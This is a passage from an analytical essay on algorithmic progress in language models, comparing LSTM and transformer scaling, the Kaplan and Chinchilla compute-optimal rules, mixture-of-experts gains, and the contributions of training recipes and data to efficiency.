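The 2017 recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it memorising a small data set. The MIT team found that an LSTM of width 64 reached a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On the fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to about 8x more compute, as much as the entire gap with the modern transformer at a similar loss. The team removed the dropout, as most people who train on web-scale text now do, but there may be other settings that nobody has reconsidered. Researchers took years to find good settings for transformers at large scale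 and never put the same effort into LSTMs.

Tuning that was equally poor at every size would shift the LSTM's line without changing its slope. To produce a false scale dependence, the tuning would have to get worse as the models grow, though only slightly. In the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the modern transformer. The LSTM fits cover only about one tenfold increase, so poor tuning would account for the whole difference in slope if it raised reducible loss by about 6 per cent more for the largest LSTMs than for the smallest.

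There is reason to suspect something like this. The team searched for learning rates at widths from 32 to 256, but its LSTMs went up to 384, so the four widest trained with learning rates extrapolated from narrower models. The LSTM's points also fit their line less well than the transformers' do. However, the team checked its choice of a single layer by training two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a shallower slope.

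The small size of the models raises a further doubt. Each network uses one table of 50,257 token vectors for both input and output. At a width of 384, the table takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent part. The table makes up a little under half of the largest transformer, but would be a tiny fraction of a frontier-size model. Gundlach and colleagues themselves report that the Kaplan rule went wrong partly because it was based on small models and did not count the parameters in such tables.

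The short passages might bias the result in either direction. Training propagated the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens at a time, which limits what it can learn about longer connections. But passages of 128 tokens remove most of the transformer's advantage on long documents, so a test on longer text might well widen the gap.

### Slopes in other studies

Earlier researchers mostly concluded that architecture changes the constant but not the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained word-predicting networks at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, on 0.1 to 40 per cent of a billion-word corpus. Two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a recurrent network with a quite different structure all improved with the same exponent, 0.0656, to within 1 per cent. The team found equally close agreement between two speech recognition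 designs, and concluded that researchers should be able to compare architectures on small data sets, since the ranking would carry over to large ones.

That conclusion does not cover the transformer, because every network in the language comparison was recurrent. The study also measured loss against the amount of data, and designs with equal exponents for data can have different exponents for compute. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grew as the 0.69th power of the data for a two-layer LSTM and as the 0.78th power for a four-layer one. If compute is roughly model size times data, dividing the data exponent of 0.0656 by 1.69 and 1.78 gives compute exponents of 0.039 and 0.037. The difference is slight, but less similar designs with equal data exponents could differ more.

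*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of English-to-German translation model, trained on 500,000 to 512 million sentence pairs. One was an ordinary transformer, one was a transformer of the kind used in GPT models, and one was a hybrid that read the source sentence with a transformer and wrote the translation with an LSTM. The same exponent described how loss fell with more data in all three. A slightly worse architecture could therefore match a better one by training on a fixed multiple of the data, whatever the target loss.

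The hybrid, however, still relies on attention to read its input. Bansal and colleagues kept all three models at about 300 million parameters, so the experiment could not show whether one benefits more than another from additional size. They say in a footnote that they do not know whether the finding would hold for very different architectures, and a pure LSTM is one such architecture.

One study outside text supports the MIT result. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained LSTMs and transformers at Amazon on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next stretch of sound. Reducible loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs. Halving the reducible loss took 34 times the compute for a transformer and 64 times for an LSTM. These LSTMs gained layers as they grew, so a restriction to one layer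 cannot explain their flatter curve. Both designs approached the same irreducible loss, which supports the MIT team's decision to subtract a single value from all its curves.

The effect is weaker in speech. With those exponents, the gain formula implies that the transformer's advantage grows about 1.5x with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with just over 2x in text. Droppo and Elibol describe one learning-rate schedule for all their models, so the concern about tuning applies to their work too. Still, a steeper line for transformers in both domains is harder to attribute to one team's mistake.

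The historical record gives little help. *Algorithmic progress in language models* let the exponents improve over time, but found that this explained almost none of the progress. A version in which progress came only through the exponents fit the data about as well as a version with no progress at all. Ho and his co-authors called the effect theoretically plausible but apparently small. However, their data come from published models with many different data sets and levels of tuning, and may well be too noisy to reveal a difference as small as the one between an LSTM and a transformer in the MIT experiments, which is about 0.02 in the exponent.

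Some theorists argue that scaling exponents are hard to change. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, trace the loss of current language models to three sources: training that stops too soon, vectors too short to represent every concept cleanly, and too few layers. In their account, the loss from each shrinks at a fixed rate whatever the details of the architecture or data, so new components would change only the constants. If a compute budget is divided in the best way, reducible loss falls in proportion to compute to the power −1/6.

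This position paper draws its evidence from refitting three families of transformers. It is consistent with the MIT finding that the four component changes since 2017 hardly altered the slope. It does not cover LSTMs, because its argument about layers depends on how transformer layers behave. If Liu and Gore are right, the move from LSTMs to transformers was unusual, and later improvements to transformers should give gains that stay constant as compute grows. Their predicted exponent of 0.167 is near the Chinchilla result but almost twice the MIT one, so theory does not yet settle which fitted line to extrapolate.

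### The transformer at small scale

Researchers could have noticed the transformer's advantage on text without large training runs. The MIT team's final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017, and the transformer was ahead in every reading at a loss of 5.3, by 5.9x or 7.9x depending on the method. For text, the argument from scale therefore concerns how large the gain became.

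In speech, by contrast, Droppo and Elibol found that the LSTM was better at small sizes, and they expected the transformer to overtake it only if the trends continued. A laboratory with a small budget would have been right to keep its LSTMs for speech. To learn that they would fall behind, it would have had to train models of several sizes and compare how quickly each architecture improved with size.

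## Compute-optimal scaling and mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues relied on other researchers' results for two parts of their 3,360x total, the 3.7x for replacing the Kaplan rule with the Chinchilla rule and the 2x for mixture of experts.

### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

At the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a budget C buys any combination of N parameters and D tokens for which

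C ≈ 6 · N · D

With 6×10²³ FLOP, a developer can train a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or one with a trillion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A model with too few parameters can't learn all the patterns in the text, and one with too many is trained on too little text to set them well. Compute-optimal scaling means choosing the model size and number of tokens that give the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

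Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for that division with transformers of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They described loss by a sum of two terms, one for the size of the model and one for the number of training steps S:

L = (N_c / N)^0.077 + (S_c / S)^0.76

N_c and S_c are fitted constants. Ten times as many steps cut the second term by 83 per cent, while a model ten times as large cuts the first by only 16 per cent. Longer training therefore soon brings little further improvement, and most extra compute should go into a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text.

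They also found that, above about 8.6×10²³ FLOP, their rule would use too little text to reach the predicted loss, according to another of their formulas. They suggested that transformers might reach their best possible performance around that point, which they described as many orders of magnitude away, but they warned that the estimate was very uncertain. GPT-3, which OpenAI released later that year, used about a third of that compute.

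### The Chinchilla experiments

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. First, they trained each model size for four lengths of time and picked the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine budgets between 6×10¹⁸ and 3×10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. Third, they fitted one formula to all the results. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. In practice this comes to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

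The team tested the rule at large scale by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text rather than 300 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

The division of compute between model size and training data does not explain all of that improvement. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training, and these changes clearly lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the division. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ FLOP each, one with 4.74 billion parameters, close to the Kaplan rule's recommendation, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their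 own. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

### Why the small runs misled

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every run, set for very long training, so in shorter runs the learning rate never came down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this and other explanations in over 900 runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then changed one thing after another. On one of their two web-text data sets, the exponent for model size fell as follows:

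| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw runs gave 0.88, and the published rule includes a calculated correction for batch size.

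Kaplan's team left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into a score for every possible token. This layer accounts for about 10 per cent of the compute in the larger of Porian's models and about 90 per cent in the smallest, so small models seemed to need far less compute than they did. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. Small models did best with little more text than that, and sometimes less, so Kaplan's team had to train them for too long to get past the warm-up. The large batches had a similar effect, because a small compute budget then allowed only a few hundred steps. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues suspected made little difference.

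Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached nearly the same answer from the opposite direction, starting with the Chinchilla formula. They left out the embedding parameters (the table of token vectors) and simulated 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's. When they trained five models of up to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. They give the training schedule a smaller role than Porian and colleagues do, but they varied only the learning rate and its decay, not the warm-up or the batch size.

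All these faults hurt the smallest models most. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warm-up and batch size lowered the loss substantially in small runs but barely in large ones. An error that shrinks with scale changes the slope of a fitted line, which causes large mistakes when the line is extended by several orders of magnitude. Uneven tuning could have skewed the MIT team's LSTM results in the same way.

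### What switching rules is worth

Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula for loss is

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number is the irreducible loss, the second term falls with model size, and the third falls with the amount of text. Because the two exponents are close, the best division raises N and D almost together. Gundlach and colleagues treat this formula as the truth and insert the sizes that the Kaplan rule gives for a budget C, which are N = 3.6×10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6×10⁴ · C^0.27. They then work out how much compute the best division would need for the same loss. The ratio of the two budgets is the gain from switching:

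M(C) = 1.85×10⁻²⁰ · C · (28,737.9 / C^0.2482 + 20.337 / C^0.0756)^6.512

At 1.3×10²² FLOP, their budget for a notable model in 2023, the Kaplan rule gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The reducible loss is then 0.526, with 0.093 from model size and 0.433 from the amount of text. The best division, 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens, has a reducible loss of 0.431, with 0.195 from model size and 0.236 from text. The Kaplan model's reducible loss is 1.22 times as high, so the best division could match it with about 3.7 times less compute (1.22 to the power 6.512).

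The two rules agree almost exactly near 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Kaplan rule makes models too small below that point and too large above it. In very large runs, almost all the remaining loss comes from the shortage of text. Because the Kaplan rule adds text slowly, this loss falls only about half as fast as under the best division, and the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simple power law for large budgets, but it gives much lower values than the full expression at the sizes that matter, such as 3.0x instead of 7.3x at 10²³ FLOP.

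Even the full expression depends on two choices that could reasonably have been made differently. The first is which constants to use in the loss formula. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate Hoffmann's fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different values, which Pearce and Song list beside the originals. The second is how to read the Kaplan rule. Kaplan and colleagues stated it for the least compute that can reach a given loss, and training at the batch size they recommend takes twice as much compute. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Gundlach's version of the rule gives a model of 7.7 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues derived 4.68 billion from Kaplan's paper. Halving the budget before applying the rule reproduces the 4.68 billion figure.

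| Compute (FLOP) | Gundlach's expression | With the refitted loss constants | With Hoffmann's reading of the Kaplan rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.0x |
| 10²¹ | 1.8x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 1.3×10²² | 3.7x | 2.4x | 2.2x |
| 10²³ | 7.3x | 3.9x | 3.9x |
| 10²⁵ | 46x | 17x | 21x |

With both changes, the gain is 1.5x at 1.3×10²² FLOP and about 8x at 10²⁵. The gain grows with scale in every version, but in 2023 it could be anywhere from 1.5x to 3.7x.

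This uncertainty doesn't affect the 3,360x total or the 88 per cent share. Gundlach and colleagues started from the curve of a transformer with a well-divided budget and worked back to the Kaplan version by dividing out the correction. If the correction is smaller, more of the combined 1,309x is due to the switch from LSTMs, but the combined figure stays the same.

### Whether developers followed the rule

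The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule. Porian and colleagues say the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but the published sizes do not match it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, Gundlach's version of the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that, because of hardware limits, researchers usually train smaller models for longer than the rule recommends.

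Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes of the largest models of the time, and their formula gives the gain that each developer could have had from the best division:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Gain available to the actual model | Gain available if the model had followed the Kaplan rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0x | 11x |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9x | 13x |
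| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3x | 16x |

So the calculated gain is two and a half to almost four times the shortfall these developers had to make up. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many developers' recipes are unknown, and they do not present the calculation as evidence of cause. But the real models support its direction. Developers kept the training text at about 300 billion tokens while their budgets grew, so the waste increased with scale.

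It is debatable whether correcting a mistake counts as algorithmic progress. For a laboratory with Gopher's budget and recipe, the correction was as useful as a new architecture, since it gave a better model for the same training compute, and that model needed less compute to run. That is progress by the definition of a compute-equivalent gain. But part of the gain exists only because the field had taken bad advice two years earlier. Measured against researchers' habits before 2020, the gain might be quite small.

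The correction can also be made only once, which matters more for forecasts. After a developer has found the best division, only refinements are left to gain from this source. (Hoffmann and colleagues did see signs that even smaller models may be best at very large budgets.) But the gain measured against the Kaplan rule keeps rising with compute, from 7.3x at 10²³ FLOP to 46x at 10²⁵ by Gundlach's expression. If compute grows 4.1x a year, this looks like progress of 1.8x a year, although every developer stopped using the old rule long ago.

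### How a mixture of experts works

A larger feedforward network can hold more, but in a dense transformer it also raises the cost of every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single network with many, called experts, and adds a small router. The router gives each expert a score for the current token, sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores, and adds up their answers, weighted by the scores:

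output = Σ scoreₑ · expertₑ(token), over the k chosen experts

If the layer has 64 experts and the router chooses two, the layer holds the parameters of 64 networks but does the arithmetic of only two, plus the small amount the router needs. The layer's sparsity is the fraction of experts that stay idle, here 62 out of 64, or 97 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues mention two mixture-of-experts models from 2021, the Switch transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion. No developer had trained a dense model of that size at the time.

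The idle experts still take up memory. In a large model, the experts are spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips to reach them. Without a correction, the router also tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers have to add a penalty that spreads the load. A gain measured in FLOP doesn't include memory use or communication between chips, so the saving in money or time may be smaller.

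The advantage plausibly grows with scale because each expert trains on only a fraction of the text. If a model has 64 experts and sends each token to two of them, each expert processes one token in 32 on average. In a short run, most experts get too little text to learn from, so a developer does better with a few experts or a dense model. A long run has enough text to train many experts, so the best number of experts should rise with the compute budget, and so should the gain over a dense model.

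### Estimates of the gain from experts

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives a constant 2x gain because they could not test it. Routing and load balancing are hard to get right in models as small as theirs. In the literature, they found a gain of slightly under 2x in image recognition and a much smaller one in a comparison at equal compute. One study reported a larger gain but did not control for compute. Gundlach and colleagues regard 2x as an upper bound for training.

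Forethought argues that this is too low and that the gain is not constant. It cites two papers that fit scaling laws to mixture-of-experts models. By its account, *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a 7x gain over a dense model at 10²² FLOP, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps increasing with compute. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because a gain that is already 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP and still growing would be more than 20x at 10²², at least about three times the other paper's figure. Forethought accepts that it is uncertain which exponent is right and relies only on the papers' agreement that the gain grows with compute.

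An earlier study found the opposite. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Clark and co-authors reported in 2022 that the benefit of adding experts diminishes as the model gets larger. But Clark's team trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan's team had done, and Hoffmann and colleagues say this may underestimate what experts can do. A larger model with more experts then spreads the same tokens over more parameters, and each expert learns less. A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule would give the larger model more text. The mistake about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text may therefore also have distorted the early evidence on experts.

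Mixture-of-experts designs have also changed. The 20x estimate comes from a paper on fine-grained experts, which are smaller and more numerous than those of earlier models. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers have recently found better ways to increase the number of experts as models grow, and that these methods may well depend on scale, but they left them out because their study ends in 2023. A gain of up to 2x could therefore be about right for the designs of 2021 and much too low for current ones. However, the 7x and 20x figures come from fitted curves, and as with the LSTM comparison, their accuracy depends on how well the dense models used for comparison were tuned.

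### What a growing gain would change

If the gain from experts grows with compute, it moves from the scale-invariant part of the MIT reconstruction to the scale-dependent part. The scale-dependent share then rises from 88 per cent to about 97, and this happens even if the gain in 2023 was only 2x. The only scale-invariant progress left is the 1.3x or so from the smaller component changes. A larger gain barely alters the share, since it is already so close to the whole, but it changes the total a great deal:

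| Gain from experts in 2023 | Total gain since 2012 | Scale-dependent share |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, constant | 3,360x | 88% |
| 2x, growing with compute | 3,360x | 97% |
| 7x, growing with compute | 12,000x | 97% |
| 20x, growing with compute | 34,000x | 98% |

These totals multiply the gains, as Gundlach and colleagues do, although gains that depend on scale combine to more than their product. Allowing for this would raise 12,000x to about 22,000x, the figure in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The agreement is weak evidence for a 7x gain from mixture-of-experts models, because better data and tokenizers would close most of the same gap without it. The recipes behind the larger estimates also came mostly after 2023, so they can hardly explain progress up to that year. A 20x gain would also push the total above the estimate that the reconstruction is meant to explain.

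A mixture-of-experts gain that grows with scale could matter more for the years since 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain rises from 2x at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7x at 10²². With compute growing 4.1x a year, measured progress against a dense transformer would then be about 1.5x a year without any new method, whereas a constant gain would add none. A growing gain would also add to the evidence for scale dependence, which otherwise comes only from the replacement of the LSTM and the correction of one bad rule. It would count against Liu and Gore's view that new components change only the constant in a transformer's scaling law. For now, the evidence that the gain grows comes from two studies whose estimates differ by at least a factor of three.

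## Gains that do not need larger scale

The gains that grow with compute come from the transformer, the correction of the Kaplan rule and probably mixture of experts. Other improvements help small models at least as much as large ones. If those improvements are big enough, developers can keep making progress without larger training runs.

### Sorting methods by their need for compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago test a new method by comparing it with the one it replaces, at a baseline level of compute and again at a higher level. They call the method compute-independent if its gains are similar at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the baseline but helps a great deal at the higher level.

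The team sorted seven well-known methods this way, and estimated most of the gains from results in the papers that introduced them.

| Method | What it changes | Estimated gain in training | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 20–50x | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses a few of many sub-networks | 7–11x | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Each token looks back at only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7x | Dependent |
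| Multi-query attention | Stores less in memory for each token | 1x | Dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the distance between tokens | 1.7x | Independent |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 1.67x | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention in blocks that suit the chip's memory | 1x in FLOP, 2–4x in time | Independent |

On these estimates the largest gains depend on compute, in line with premise 1. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, wrote for Epoch AI that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain. Multiplying the gains in the table and taking logarithms, as the MIT team did with its own list, gives 86 to 89 per cent, close to the MIT figure of 88 per cent, although the two teams disagree about whether mixture of experts depends on scale.

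The sorting rests on few tests. Most estimates compare two models at a single size, so they cannot show how a gain changes with scale. The figure for rotary encoding comes from a 65-million-parameter model that matched a 110-million-parameter one, and the figure for layer normalisation comes from an LSTM that needed 60 per cent of the usual training steps. Josephson acknowledges that the team relied on the literature and its own small experiments rather than tests at many scales.

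Some of the labels also depend on where a method is useful. The team calls sparse attention compute-dependent because it matters most for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process. Multi-query attention gets the same label mainly because it makes a finished model generate text about 12 times as fast. That benefit matters more as models grow, but it is unrelated to training efficiency. The transformer also fits the two classes badly. In text, it was already well ahead of the LSTM in the MIT team's small runs, so its benefit was never "unrealised" at low compute, and its lead then grew.

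### The nanoGPT experiments

The Chicago team tested five of the methods, and a combination of three of them, on nanoGPT, a minimal open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It left out mixture of experts, which is hard to build at such a small size, and used an ordinary nanoGPT as the baseline. The models had about 50 million or about 110 million parameters, and each trained for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

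The target was the baseline's final loss. If a method reached that loss in 25,000 steps, its gain was 2x. If a method never reached it, the team instead counted how many steps the baseline had needed to match the method's best loss.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
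| FlashAttention | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Last three combined | 3.48x | 1.80x |

The 3.48x gain is good evidence that a laboratory with very little compute can benefit from better methods, but poor evidence that the benefit is the same at every scale. The combined gain fell by half when the model slightly more than doubled in size, and by the team's own rule, a gain that shrinks this fast is not compute-independent. The MIT team measured only 1.44x for rotary encoding in a model of 3.6 million parameters, so the three results do not form a steady trend, and it is hard to say whether the decline would continue. The runs were also short. A full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 steps to finish learning, and a method that mainly speeds up early training would look better in a short run than in a complete one.

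The two compute-dependent methods, sparse attention and multi-query attention, made the smaller model worse and came close to a 1x gain, meaning no change, in the larger one. The team expected this pattern, but its published losses are inconsistent with its published gains. At the larger size, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, while the baseline got no lower than 3.542. Both methods therefore reached the baseline's final loss within 50,000 steps, so by the team's definition their gains should be at least 1x. The true gain for sparse attention may be well above that, because the team reports a 1.42x gain for layer normalisation, which had a worse final loss. Correcting the error, wherever it lies, would probably strengthen the case that sparse attention needs scale. But the larger model used only slightly more than twice the compute of the smaller one,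 so the experiment can suggest little more than the direction of the trend.

FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, so its gain in FLOP is 1x by construction, and all the saving is in time. Training took 83 minutes instead of 106 for the smaller model (1.3 times as fast) and 320 instead of 484 for the larger (1.5 times as fast). A method can therefore have the same FLOP gain at every scale and still save a larger share of training time on larger models.

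### Yearly recipes and yearly data

The Chicago team kept the training data fixed, but a later experiment varied both the data and the model, which makes it the most useful test so far of how much progress a small run can show. The experimenters picked one public model recipe (architecture, optimizer, initial settings and learning-rate schedule) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The 2019 pair was GPT-2 and OpenWebText, which holds about 9 billion tokens. The 2025 pair was OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection drawn from the whole web.

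The researchers trained combinations of recipe and data at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes to find the best balance between parameters and training text. They scored every model on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because text collections differ in how easy they are to predict, which makes loss an unsuitable measure. They calculated the gain from a newer recipe or collection as the compute the reference needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the newer one needed.

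At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data gave a 12.0x gain over the 2019 data, and the 2025 model recipe gave a 3.7x gain over the 2019 recipe. Over six years, that is 1.51x a year from data and 1.24x a year from the recipe. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

The experimenters also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16×10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

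score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the data

The formula explained 88 per cent of the variance. (The MIT team's 88 per cent, which is a share of progress, is unrelated.) The remaining 12 per cent includes any interaction between recipe and data, as well as random noise, which may be considerable because each combination was run only once. The experimenters conclude that improvements in recipe and data are mostly independent, so a better recipe does not need a particular data set to work.

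The gains from the recipe and the data add up in benchmark points, but they are not independent in compute. If they were, they would multiply to 44x. Replacing both the recipe and the data raised efficiency only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. So with the 2025 data already in place, the 2025 recipe added only about 1.25x. This can happen because a benchmark point can take a different multiple of compute at different levels of performance. Scale is another possible reason. A model with 15 times the efficiency matches the old one at about 7×10¹⁷ FLOP, and newer recipes may help less in runs that small.

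Even so, a 12x gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a serious problem for a strong version of premise 1. That budget is about 30,000 times smaller than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-3, and a university group could afford it. The largest gain at that scale came from choosing better training text.

The experimenters caution that some model improvements may help only at larger scale or with texts longer than the 2,048 tokens they used, and that their experiment does not measure methods that make a finished model more efficient to run. They tuned the learning rate with some care but few other settings, and they expect a different choice of yearly recipes, collections or benchmarks to change the results. For example, the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with general multiple-choice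 questions. They also argue that measuring compute efficiency undervalues model research, whose main contribution may have been to keep very large runs stable and within the chips' memory. If so, the 2025 recipes matter most at sizes the experiment could not reach.

### The argument that progress is mostly data

Before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had similarly argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls Millidge's the best argument he knows for that position. Developers used to train on barely curated web text, but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, has had more than $1 billion in revenue.

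Architectures have changed much less. Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but does far better on standard tests. Ho makes a related point about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. If software progress were 10x a year, his best guess, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and he doubts that the visible changes in architecture could explain so large a gain.

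Byrnes offers a rough check in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes tentatively splits this 600-fold saving into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from software tuned to the chips and 8x from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the split is only a plausible account. But his 8x for data and 5x for algorithms are not far from the 12.0x and 3.7x in the grid experiment, and neither the nanochat comparison nor the grid experiment involves a large training run.

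Revenue figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Laboratories spend much more on researchers and compute for experiments than on buying data, and much of the improvement in public text collections came from research into how to select and mix text that anyone could download.

The measured gain from better training data also depends heavily on the test. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web documents by their similarity to questions from ten benchmarks and trained a model on the top tenth. On those benchmarks, the gain over the same web text without the ranking was 4.7x, ranging from 1.8x on a test of pronoun meaning to 10.4x on school science questions. On 39 other benchmarks, however, the model did slightly worse than one trained on text from a general-purpose filter. Some of the measured progress in data may therefore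 come from a closer match between training text and tests, which benefits only people who care about those tasks.

Byrnes adds that such gains probably show up in benchmarks and applications rather than in loss. The evidence for scale dependence, from LSTMs to the Chinchilla rule, comes mostly from measurements of loss, so comparing a 12x data gain with a 352x transformer gain mixes two measures as well as two scales.

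### Data gains in larger runs

The grid experiment cannot show how a data gain changes at frontier scale, and other evidence suggests that two effects pull in opposite directions.

The size of a dataset matters more as training runs grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText's 9 billion were just enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use almost 6 trillion and would have to repeat OpenWebText about 640 times, so a modern dataset would have an enormous advantage from its size alone. This part of the data gain depends on scale, as the Chinchilla correction does, because the old choice was adequate for small runs but gets steadily worse as runs grow.

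Strict filtering, by contrast, helps less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) described a trade-off between data quality and repetition for models that learn from images and text together. A developer with a large compute budget may do better training on three good batches twice each than on the best batch six times. The Apple study found the same pattern in language models, where the best share of documents to keep rose from the top 3 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30 per cent at 10²³.

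In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of high-quality text into a large supply of ordinary web text. Up to about 5 billion training tokens, the model did best when the high-quality text was the top 5 per cent of documents. After that, the top 10 per cent, a larger but slightly lower-quality set, worked better. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10 per cent gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent, which the model had by then trained on too many times.

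In tests by Mohri and colleagues, the compute needed before unfiltered web text gives better results than filtered text rose quickly with the supply of text. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over a 670-million-token sample, three over a 2-billion-token sample, and ten over a 10-billion-token sample. That is why the compute projected for the whole archive is as high as 10³⁰ FLOP, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Filtering should therefore remain useful for years, but with a looser filter as compute budgets grow.

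*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) did not find this trend. Its tests of different filter strengths at several levels of compute showed no clear pattern after allowing for noise. The paper suggests that the Apple result differs because it relies on extrapolation. That is a fair criticism of the 10²³ figure, since the Apple team based its scaling laws on training runs of only up to about 6×10²¹ FLOP.

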